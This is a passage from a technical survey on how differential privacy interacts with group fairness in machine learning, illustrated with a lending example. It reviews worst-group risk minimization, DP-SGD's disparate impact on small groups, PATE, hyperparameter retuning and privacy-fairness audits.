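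Privacy can be the main cause of such a loss. If rare types have three records on average, an algorithm that memorizes labels misclassifies 2.5% of their applicants. Any purely differentially private algorithm with ε = 0.1 misclassifies at least 43%, by the bound behind the earlier table of discrepancies. When half of each category repays, exact equalized odds requires the model to be equally accurate for both categories. Privacy therefore lowers the best achievable accuracy from at least 97.5% to at most about 57%. Jagielski and colleagues' method of adding noise to counts avoids this loss because it protects only the group label, so the underlying model can still memorize who repaid.

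Xue and Yu write that their method extends to equal opportunity with minor changes. Say and colleagues leave equalized odds and multiple sensitive attributes to future work, and note that equalized odds would require outcomes in the fairness phase too. Measuring either criterion also leaves fewer usable records. If 40% of a group of 5,000 repay, its true positive rate is computed from only 2,000 people, and the noise on the gap rises from 0.002 to 0.005.

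### The error of the worst-off group

Accuracy discrepancy also has a weakness, since a lender can reduce it by making more mistakes about the majority. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) instead studies how to make the highest error rate of any group as low as possible. Suppose the lowest error rates a lender can achieve are 20% for one group and 5% for another. Equalizing them means raising the 5% to 20%, which helps nobody. A minimax solution leaves every group at least as well off as a solution with equal error rates. By this standard, very strict privacy does not become fair just because it makes the model bad for everyone.

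Zhou and Bassily (2024), in *Differentially Private Worst-group Risk Minimization*, began the systematic study of this goal under approximate differential privacy. They measure how much the worst-off group's average loss exceeds the lowest value that any single model could achieve. Their theory covers convex losses, such as that of logistic regression, but not neural networks. For K groups with n records each, N = Kn records in total and a model with d parameters, their main algorithm has an excess loss of order

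1/√n + √d/(nε) = √(K/N) + K√d/(Nε).

The √d/(nε) term is the cost of privacy. It exceeds the sampling term when n is below d/ε².

The algorithm runs for about log₂ n rounds, each using fresh records from every group. In each round it solves a game in which the model lowers a weighted average of the groups' losses while the weights shift towards the groups with the highest losses. A penalty keeps the model close to the previous round's, so one record can move the solution only slightly, and Gaussian noise hides that movement. The penalty doubles every round, and the noise shrinks.

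Zhou and Bassily also give an algorithm for a learner that can request new records from any group. In each round it picks a group at random according to the current weights, then draws one record to update the model and another to update the weights. Groups that are hard to learn therefore supply more of the data. The excess loss is of order √(√d/(εN)) + √(K/(Nε²)). The table compares the two for N = 100,000, d = 100 and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

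| Groups | Records per group | Fixed data, sampling term | Fixed data, privacy term | Records on request, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50,000 | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.024 |
| 200 | 500 | 0.045 | 0.02 | 0.055 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

These figures show only how the error scales. The theorem's logarithmic factor for the sampling term is about 800 here, so the proven bound guarantees nothing at this sample size.

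For fixed datasets of equal size, Zhou and Bassily prove a lower bound that matches their rate up to logarithmic factors, so the formula applies whether the number of groups stays fixed or grows in proportion to N. With a fixed number of groups, the privacy term falls in proportion to 1/N. If the number grows with N, each group keeps the same number of records and neither term shrinks. Requesting more records helps only a lender that can find more people from the groups its model predicts poorly. Zhou and Bassily leave open the best possible rate when a lender can choose which groups to sample.

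*Private Algorithms for Stochastic Saddle Points and Variational Inequalities* (Bassily, Guzmán and Menart, 2024) obtains a rate of the same form, 1/√n + √d/(nε), for a wider family of convex games, and gives worst-group learning as an example. Unlike Zhou and Bassily's analysis, this result does not require the objective to be linear in the group weights.

### Unknown groups and groups of unequal size

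A lender may not know which groups its model will perform poorly for. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Private Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization under Distributional Uncertainty*, train models, including neural networks, without naming any groups. Their objective F is the maximum, over all reweightings of the records, of the weighted average loss minus a penalty for departing from equal weights. Their bound on the expected size of the gradient is of order (√d/(Nε))^(2/3) and does not include the number of groups. As in Lowy and colleagues' theorem, a small gradient does not ensure a good model, because F may still be high.

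The penalty also weakens the protection for rare groups. In the version based on KL divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, putting all the weight on a group with a share s of the records incurs a penalty of λ₀ ln(1/s), where λ₀ sets the penalty's strength. The group's loss can therefore exceed F by up to that amount, which is 0.7λ₀ for a group with half of the records and 4.6λ₀ for a group with 1%.

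Known groups usually differ in size. In *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) point out that Zhou and Bassily's version of DP-SGD assumes equal sizes. When sizes differ, its privacy guarantee depends on the smallest group. Multiplying a small group's gradients by a larger weight could compensate for its size, but DP-SGD clips the gradients after they are weighted, which may undo the weighting.

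Their algorithm, ASC, draws more records from the groups with the highest losses. People who are sampled more often need more protection, so ASC clips their gradients more tightly, which gives every group the same privacy guarantee at each step. In their experiments, ASC was substantially more accurate on the worst-off group than earlier methods, without lowering average accuracy. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues describe Zhou and Bassily's paper as the only earlier work on learning a truly fair and private model, though *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (2022) had already used DP-SGD to train models on the worst group's loss.

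Sampling a small group more often cannot fully compensate for its size. Over a long training run with a fixed privacy budget, the clipping threshold has to fall in inverse proportion to the sampling rate. A group's maximum contribution to each step is therefore proportional to its number of members, however often the algorithm samples them. The maximum for a group of 500 is a hundredth of the maximum for a group of 50,000.

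ASC protects a person's features and outcome but not the group label. Jagielski and colleagues protect only the group label, so neither guarantee would be enough for a lender that has to protect the whole record.

### Many overlapping groups

Applicants belong to several groups, so if the lender counts each applicant by sex, age band and region, one person's record appears in three groups' datasets. An algorithm that gives each entry pure differential privacy with parameter ε then guarantees the person only 3ε, which is weaker. Zhou and Bassily's rates do not account for this.

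Multi-group learning, which researchers have mostly studied without privacy, allows groups to overlap in any way. It seeks one predictor that does nearly as well in every group as the best predictor for that group in a fixed class. Small groups are difficult here too. The algorithm in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability* (2021) gives its guarantee only for groups above a minimum share of the population, and the number of records it needs grows in inverse proportion to that share.

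Differential privacy can reduce how much data such learning needs. These algorithms repeatedly look for a group with poor predictions, correct those predictions and check again on the same records. They can mistakenly correct for random quirks of the data, and privacy noise prevents this by limiting the influence of each record. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) uses this idea to make predicted probabilities match actual rates within many overlapping groups. If the smallest group makes up a share s of the population, the required number of records grows as 1/s^(3/2), compared with 1/s^6 for a simpler approach. For a share of 1%, these factors are a thousand and a trillion.

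*Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) applies the same idea to multi-group learning. Its algorithm starts with the best predictor for the whole population. It then tests each combination of a group and a replacement predictor by multiplying the improvement in the group's average loss by the group's share of the records. It adds Laplace noise to this product and to a threshold. If the noisy product exceeds the noisy threshold, the algorithm adopts the replacement for that group and starts testing again. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the excess loss in a group with share s is at most of order N^(−2/5)/s.

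The number of groups enters the bound only through those logarithms. With 100,000 records and 1,000 candidate predictors, going from a thousand groups to a million raises the bound by about 18%, whereas reducing a group's share from 10% to 1% raises it tenfold. The bound grows slowly with the number of groups because the privacy loss depends mainly on how many corrections the algorithm makes, not on how many groups it checks. This helps a rare group little, since even a large improvement for its members is small once multiplied by their share.

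The noise is meant to prevent overfitting, but the paper also states that the algorithm is differentially private. The algorithm as written is not private, because it chooses the initial predictor from the data without noise, and changing one record can change that choice. Starting from a predictor fixed in advance, or choosing one with the exponential mechanism, would fix this.

Training a separate model for each task can require many more records. *Simultaneous Private Learning of Multiple Concepts* (2015) considers k different labels for the same people, such as whether each borrower repays, moves house or changes jobs. When no available classifier fits the labels perfectly, the number of records needed under approximate differential privacy grows roughly as √k, and for some simple kinds of classifier no algorithm can avoid this growth. The lower bound does not apply directly to overlapping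 groups, which share a single outcome, but it suggests that a lender should avoid training a separate private model for every group an applicant belongs to.

### How to tell which limit fits a dataset

Counting the records in each subgroup helps, but subgroups of similar size can fare very differently, as the two divisions of CelebA show. One likely reason is that a model learns about some subgroups from the records of people outside them.

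The lender could measure how much they help. It would run its private training algorithm twice, once on all the data and once with a subgroup's n records replaced by records from other people, and compare the error rates on new members of that subgroup. Under pure differential privacy, averaged over the algorithm's random choices,

error with the subgroup's records ≥ e^(−εn) × error without them.

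This is the usual bound for n changed records, applied to the probability of a mistake. For a subgroup with five records and ε = 0.1, if the error without those records is 40%, including them cannot bring it below 24%. If the error without them is already 3%, the model has learned nearly everything it needs from the other applicants' records, and the subgroup's small size does little harm. With 300 records, the lower limit is practically zero in both cases.

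A single rare subgroup has too few members for a reliable test, so the lender would have to pool results across many subgroups. If a large share of applicants belonged to subgroups with εn below about 1 and a high error when the model was trained without their records, the dataset would resemble the long-tail model. If few did, this obstacle would be small, though the training method could still treat groups unequally.

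The inequality identifies subgroups on which a private algorithm must fail, but it does not guarantee good results for the rest. Such a guarantee would require a theorem that bounds a private model's error on each small subgroup in terms of n, ε and what the model can learn from everyone else. The fairness bounds of Xue and Yu and of Say and colleagues limit only the gap in approval rates. Zhou and Bassily's rate for fixed data counts only the records in each group, so it does not reflect what a group's members have in common with others.

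## Whether private training widens group gaps in practice

Most experiments on this question train a model without a fairness constraint, retrain it privately, and compare how much accuracy each group loses. Far fewer impose privacy and fairness together. The two kinds of experiment can produce different results, because a fairness constraint might close a gap that private training opens.

### The first experiments

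In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (joined by Omid Poursaeed for the conference version) reported that DP-SGD reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups. They trained networks for five tasks, each with and without differential privacy, mostly aiming for an ε below 10.

| Task | Training data | ε | Where privacy cost the most accuracy |
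| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender from photographs | 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces | Target below 10 | Darker-skinned faces |
| Age from photographs | 60,000 faces | Target below 10 | Small combinations of age, gender and skin colour |
| Sentiment of tweets | 60,000 in standard American English, 1,000 in African-American English | 3.87 and 8.99 | African-American English |
| Type of plant or animal | 60,000 images in eight classes | 4.67 | Most of the smaller classes |
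| Next word in Reddit posts | 80,000 users | Above 10 | Users with medium-sized vocabularies |

Private training also tended to reduce accuracy the most where the ordinary model was already weak. There were exceptions. Both networks recognized reptiles well, even though the data contained few of them, and the private language model did better than the ordinary one for users with tiny vocabularies, because it mostly predicted very common words.

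Some of this evidence is weak. The test set for gender had the same proportion of darker-skinned faces as the training data, so it contained only about 83 of them. An accuracy of 80% on 83 images has a standard error of about four percentage points. The tweet task was also partly artificial. The private network did not learn it well at first, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov gave 90% of the tweets an emoji that indicated both sentiment and dialect.

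They compared only accuracy between groups. Equal opportunity made little sense for these tasks, since none of the answers benefits the person the way a loan does.

### Why clipping and noise do more harm together

To find the cause, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and cut the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. An ordinary network classified 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s correctly. A network trained with DP-SGD at ε = 6.23 and δ = 10⁻⁶ classified 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s correctly. Accuracy on the 8s was 93% with either clipping or noise alone, so the large drop occurred only when the two were combined.

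Each training step uses a batch of 256 images, with an average of 2.3 images of an 8 and about 28 of each other digit. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for the 8s had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for the other digits, because the network was making larger mistakes on the 8s. These longer gradients partly make up for the small number of 8s, which together have at least a third as much influence on the step as each other digit.

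Clipping every gradient to a length of 1 removes this compensation. The 8s can contribute at most 2.3 to the total and a common digit about 28, so the influence of the 8s drops to a twelfth of a common digit's. DP-SGD then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction. At best, the signal from a common digit is 35 times as large as the noise, and the signal from the 8s is three times as large. After 60 passes through the data, the unclipped gradients for the 8s still had a length of about 110, a sign that the network was far from fitting them, and longer training did not close the gap.

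The privacy guarantee does not require a loss of this size. The lower bound for rare subgroups, 1/(1 + e^(ℓε)), is practically zero for 500 records at ε = 6.23. The loss comes from how DP-SGD learns, so another private method might avoid it.

Group size only partly explains which groups lose more accuracy. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one experiment in which private training lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points on well-represented classes and by 68 points on an underrepresented one. But on two tabular datasets, Adult and Dutch, the smaller group did not always lose more. In one comparison, men lost more accuracy than women even though the non-private model was less accurate for women. The paper suggests that the complexity of each group's data also matters, since a group that is hard to fit produces large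 gradients whatever its size.

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Its upper bounds on each group's test loss depend on the strength of the group's informative features, how much clipping shortens the group's gradients, and the group's share of the data. These bounds suggest why losses might differ between groups, but they do not prove that the losses must differ.

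### Noisy voting instead of noisy gradients

PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) avoids clipping. A lender using it might split its records into, say, 50 parts and train a separate model, called a teacher, on each part in the ordinary way. The teachers then vote on the label of each example in a public, unlabelled dataset. The algorithm adds noise to the vote counts, and a student model learns from the winning labels. One person's record can influence only one teacher, and so only one vote per example.

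Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021), in *DP-SGD vs PATE*, compared DP-SGD with PATE on MNIST, using 500 training images of the digit 8 and 5,000 of every other digit. They trained each model five times at ε = 0.5, 5 and 15. At every ε, PATE was at least about twice as accurate as DP-SGD on the 8s, though it too did worse on the 8s than on the other digits. Uniyal and colleagues suggest that a small class's gradients are better preserved in PATE because its teachers train without noise, and that the teachers' differing mistakes partly cancel out.

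But splitting the data among too many teachers hurts small groups. Results were best with ten teachers, each of which received about 50 of the 8s. When 250 teachers received two each, accuracy on the 8s fell almost to zero. A single teacher also did badly, because the noise can easily outweigh one vote.

PATE had no such advantage on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Uniyal and colleagues kept half as many 8s as other digits, and at ε = 5 and ε = 8 both methods classified fewer than 5% of the 8s correctly. Random guessing would have gotten 10% right, so both must have almost stopped predicting 8. PATE also used public images that DP-SGD did not, and a lender may have no comparable public data.

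### Retuning the private model

The learning rate, batch size and other training settings that work best for an ordinary model may work poorly for a private one. In 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues argued that earlier studies had reused the ordinary settings, and that private training need not increase unfairness if researchers choose settings for the private model. This criticism applies only partly to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's MNIST experiment, which used the learning rate that worked best with privacy.

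In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested the argument on six datasets at ε = 5. They tried up to 384 combinations of settings per dataset and chose the most accurate. The table lists each model's accuracy, the difference in accuracy between the two groups, and the equalized odds gap.

| Data and groups | Ordinary | Private, ordinary settings | Private, retuned |
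| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, income, by sex | 0.856 / 0.113 / 0.066 | 0.849 / 0.120 / 0.082 | 0.853 / 0.118 / 0.065 |
| Law school, bar exam, by sex | 0.858 / 0.020 / 0.041 | 0.824 / 0.022 / 0.006 | 0.830 / – / 0.005 |
| COMPAS, re-arrest, by sex | 0.653 / 0.049 / 0.244 | 0.546 / 0.115 / 0.073 | 0.648 / 0.027 / 0.285 |
| Employment, by difficulty seeing | 0.833 / 0.008 / 0.418 | 0.832 / 0.005 / 0.477 | 0.833 / 0.007 / 0.476 |
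| CelebA, gender, by eyeglasses | 0.961 / 0.054 / 0.171 | 0.938 / 0.091 / 0.269 | 0.944 / 0.093 / 0.254 |
| MNIST, few 8s, compared with 2s | 0.978 / 0.088 / – | 0.898 / 0.334 / – | 0.919 / 0.363 / – |

(The published accuracy difference for the retuned law school model, 0.092, is probably a misprint, since the paper also reports that retuning reduced the difference.)

Retuning made the private model more accurate on all six datasets but did not reliably make it fairer. On COMPAS, it removed the extra accuracy gap between groups that privacy had caused, but on Adult it removed only part of that gap. On CelebA and MNIST, the gap stayed far larger than the ordinary model's.

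The answer also depends on the fairness measure. In the employment data, private training hardly affected the difference in accuracy between groups but widened the equalized odds gap by about 0.06. On COMPAS with the ordinary settings, the difference in accuracy more than doubled while the equalized odds gap fell from 0.24 to 0.07. That model was right 54.6% of the time, little better than the 52% that a constant classifier would achieve. It gave nearly everyone the same answer, and any model that does this will have a small equalized odds gap. Retuning restored both the accuracy and the gap.

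Demelius and colleagues also reanalysed the results of de Oliveira and colleagues, who had measured how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones within each group. Private training with the ordinary settings had significantly widened the gap between groups on this measure in only two of five datasets, and retuning removed the effect in one of those two. Both analyses use significance tests with few runs per model (five in Demelius and colleagues' work) and don't correct for the number of comparisons, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

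Changing the training method can also help. DPSGD-Global-Adapt scales all gradients by the same factor instead of shortening only the long ones, which better preserves the direction of each step. After retuning, it reduced the difference in accuracy from 0.363 to 0.256 on MNIST and from 0.093 to 0.080 on CelebA, but made no significant difference to this measure on the other four datasets.

Searching for good settings also uses the private data, but the stated ε of 5 covers the training of only one model. Adding up the privacy losses from 384 private models would give an ε of 1,920, though specialized search methods can give much better guarantees. Demelius and colleagues cite evidence that tuning usually leaks little information in practice.

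### When more data narrows the difference

Mangold and colleagues, in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2022), give a theoretical reason to expect private training to affect fairness less as the dataset grows. They prove that a small change in a model's parameters can cause only a limited change in its group fairness measures. Private training changes the parameters less when there are more records, so the private model's fairness approaches that of a model trained without privacy.

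Suppose the lender uses a linear model and approves everyone with a score above zero, and privacy noise can move any score by at most 0.1. Only applicants with scores between −0.1 and 0.1 can then receive a different decision, so a group whose members mostly score near the threshold can be affected most. If 3% of group 0 and 8% of group 1 score in that range, the gap in approval rates can change by at most 11 percentage points. With ten times as many records, the noise moves scores about a tenth as far, and fewer applicants score close enough to zero to be affected.

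The result that the difference shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size depends on the training problem having a single best solution, as in regularized logistic regression. It therefore does not cover the deep networks used in most DP-SGD experiments. It also compares the private model only with a non-private one, which may itself be unfair.

Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023) studied noise that people add to their own data before anyone collects it. They randomized several sensitive attributes, much as Mozannar and colleagues randomize the group label, and then trained models as usual. On three benchmark datasets, fairness improved slightly and performance barely changed. One likely reason is that a model relies less on an attribute once noise makes it less informative. They did not clip gradients during training, so the result does not contradict the findings on DP-SGD.

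### Predicting the effect from the data

*Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, by Nichani and colleagues, tries to predict from the data whether noise will widen or narrow a gap. It uses Chernoff information, which measures how well the features separate people with different labels. For one group, let P₀ be the distribution of the defaulters' features and P₁ that of the repayers'. Then

C(P₀, P₁) = −min log ∫ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u dx, with the minimum taken over u between 0 and 1.

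If the two distributions are identical, C is zero and the features don't help predict the label. The larger C is, the easier the labels are to predict, and the best possible classifier has an error rate of at most e^(−C). Nichani and colleagues calculate C separately for each group and call the absolute difference between the two values the Chernoff difference.

They represent privacy by adding Gaussian noise with variance η² to the features. If both distributions in a group are bell curves with variance σ² and their centres are a distance d apart, then

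C = d² / (8(σ² + η²)).

Noise lowers C in both groups, but by a larger proportion where σ² is small. The difference between the groups can therefore grow or shrink. Nichani and colleagues identify three patterns and give an example of each. The table shows the results of adding noise with η² = 1 to their examples, with error rates calculated for the best classifier in each group.

| Example | Chernoff difference | Error in first group | Error in second group | Gap between the error rates |
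| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.26 → 3.88 | 0.03% → 0.08% | 0.1% → 7.4% | 0.1 → 7.3 points |
| 2 | 11.10 → 0.30 | 18.0% → 19.2% | 0.0% → 12.2% | 18.0 → 7.0 points |
| 3 | 4.89 → 2.10 | 0.1% → 1.8% | 20.2% → 33.4% | 20.2 → 31.6 points |

In the first example, noise hurts the second group much more, and both measures of the gap grow. In the second example, the gap narrows, but only because decisions for the second group are no longer nearly perfect. Nichani and colleagues call this "free fairness" because adding noise can allow a smaller gap than a deliberately adjusted model without noise, at the same overall accuracy. But noise also causes the best classifier for each group to make more mistakes.

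In the third example, the Chernoff difference falls by more than half while the gap between the error rates widens by 11 percentage points. The Chernoff difference is logarithmic, so it mainly reflects the ratio of the error rates, which falls from over 300 to under 20. Nichani and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is multiplicative, whereas the usual fairness criteria subtract one rate from another. Because both types of error are equally common in these examples, the last column is also the equalized odds gap. A lender that had to keep this gap below γ could draw the wrong conclusion from the Chernoff difference.

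The formula also assumes that the noise affects the features the model uses to make decisions. If the lender added noise only to its training records and used new applicants' exact features, the best threshold in each group would still lie halfway between the two centres. With enough records, the model would find nearly the same threshold, and the gap would hardly change.

Nichani and colleagues use a neural network to estimate Chernoff information for real data, where the distributions are unknown. As they added noise, the Chernoff difference stayed nearly flat on Adult, rose slightly on high school students' mathematics scores and fell on MNIST, where pairs of digits stood in for groups. They did not use DP-SGD, and they report the amount of noise instead of an ε. By the simplest formula in their appendix, an ε of about 1 with δ = 0.00001 requires noise with a standard deviation of 9.7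 on every feature, even if no record has a norm above 1. Other methods need less noise, but the experiments do not show which pattern would occur at a particular ε.

### Imposing privacy and fairness together

Fairness constraints can also weaken privacy. Chang and Shokri (2021) tested this with membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a person's record was in the training data. Fairness constraints made the attack more successful against disadvantaged groups. To meet a constraint, a model may have to fit a small group more closely, which gives each member's record more influence on the model.

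Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, tested five fairness methods on six real datasets and a synthetic one. They found a less consistent effect, with the method and the model determining whether fairness weakened privacy. The smallest subgroups were still the most exposed, with or without a fairness method. A method that imposes fairness during training reduced the risk for random forests but did badly on single decision trees and neural networks. Giving more weight to underrepresented combinations of group and outcome slightly reduced the risk for these simpler models.

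Suleymanov and colleagues then combined fairness methods with private training, using private random forests with ε between 1 and 50 and neural networks trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8. For most subgroups in the real data, the attack's success rate fell to within two percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. The privacy guarantee alone is far weaker, since an ε of 8 would in principle allow an attacker to be right 99.97% of the time.

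The protection often made predictions less useful. Each subgroup in the audit combines a group with a true outcome, so accuracy among people with a positive outcome is the true positive rate. In one comparison on bank marketing data, making a random forest private lowered this rate by 55 percentage points for customers under 25 and by 43 for older ones, to below 5% in both groups. Accuracy among people with a negative outcome rose because the private forest predicted "no" for almost everyone. None of the four fairness methods in the comparison prevented this. Suleymanov and colleagues note that fairness scores often improved under privacy because the models gave nearly everyone the same prediction.

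In one comparison on COMPAS, the effect of adding DP-SGD depended on the fairness method already in use. When the network used reweighting, adding DP-SGD changed accuracy by less than 7 points in every subgroup. When the network instead imposed fairness during training, adding DP-SGD lowered the true positive rate to below 5%, a drop of 38 points in one racial group and 73 in the other.

The privacy of these combined models is less certain than their accuracy. Suleymanov and colleagues apply differential privacy only during training, but several of the fairness methods alter the training data first. If a method creates artificial records from real ones, one person's record can influence several training examples. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warned that DP-SGD's usual guarantee does not hold for oversampled or overweighted records, so the stated ε may be too low. Say and colleagues' DP2DP lost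 much less accuracy in their own tests, but its stated ε is also uncertain.

### What an experiment can test about a theorem

A private model that is accurate and fair on Adult does not contradict Agarwal's theorem. The theorem concerns a purely private algorithm that guarantees fairness on every dataset, while an experiment runs the algorithm a few times on one or several datasets. Even if 20 runs all produce fair models, the failure probability could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The lender escapes the theorem with a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰, which no experiment could distinguish from zero.

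An unfair model trained with DP-SGD does not confirm the theorem either, because the theorem covers only pure privacy. One method's failure also doesn't prove that a loss is unavoidable, because a better method may exist. PATE's results on MNIST showed that much of DP-SGD's loss on the rare 8s was avoidable, at least with public images to learn from.

Experiments are more useful for testing general claims about private training. The results on Adult and Dutch refute the claim that it always lowers accuracy more for the smaller group.

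A proven lower bound on error can also help detect a false privacy claim. Suppose a researcher adds many artificial subgroups to a dataset, each with five records that share a randomly chosen label the features cannot otherwise predict. An algorithm with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 must misclassify new members of these subgroups at least 38% of the time on average. If an algorithm claimed to meet that guarantee has a long-run error rate of 10%, its actual ε must be at least 0.44.
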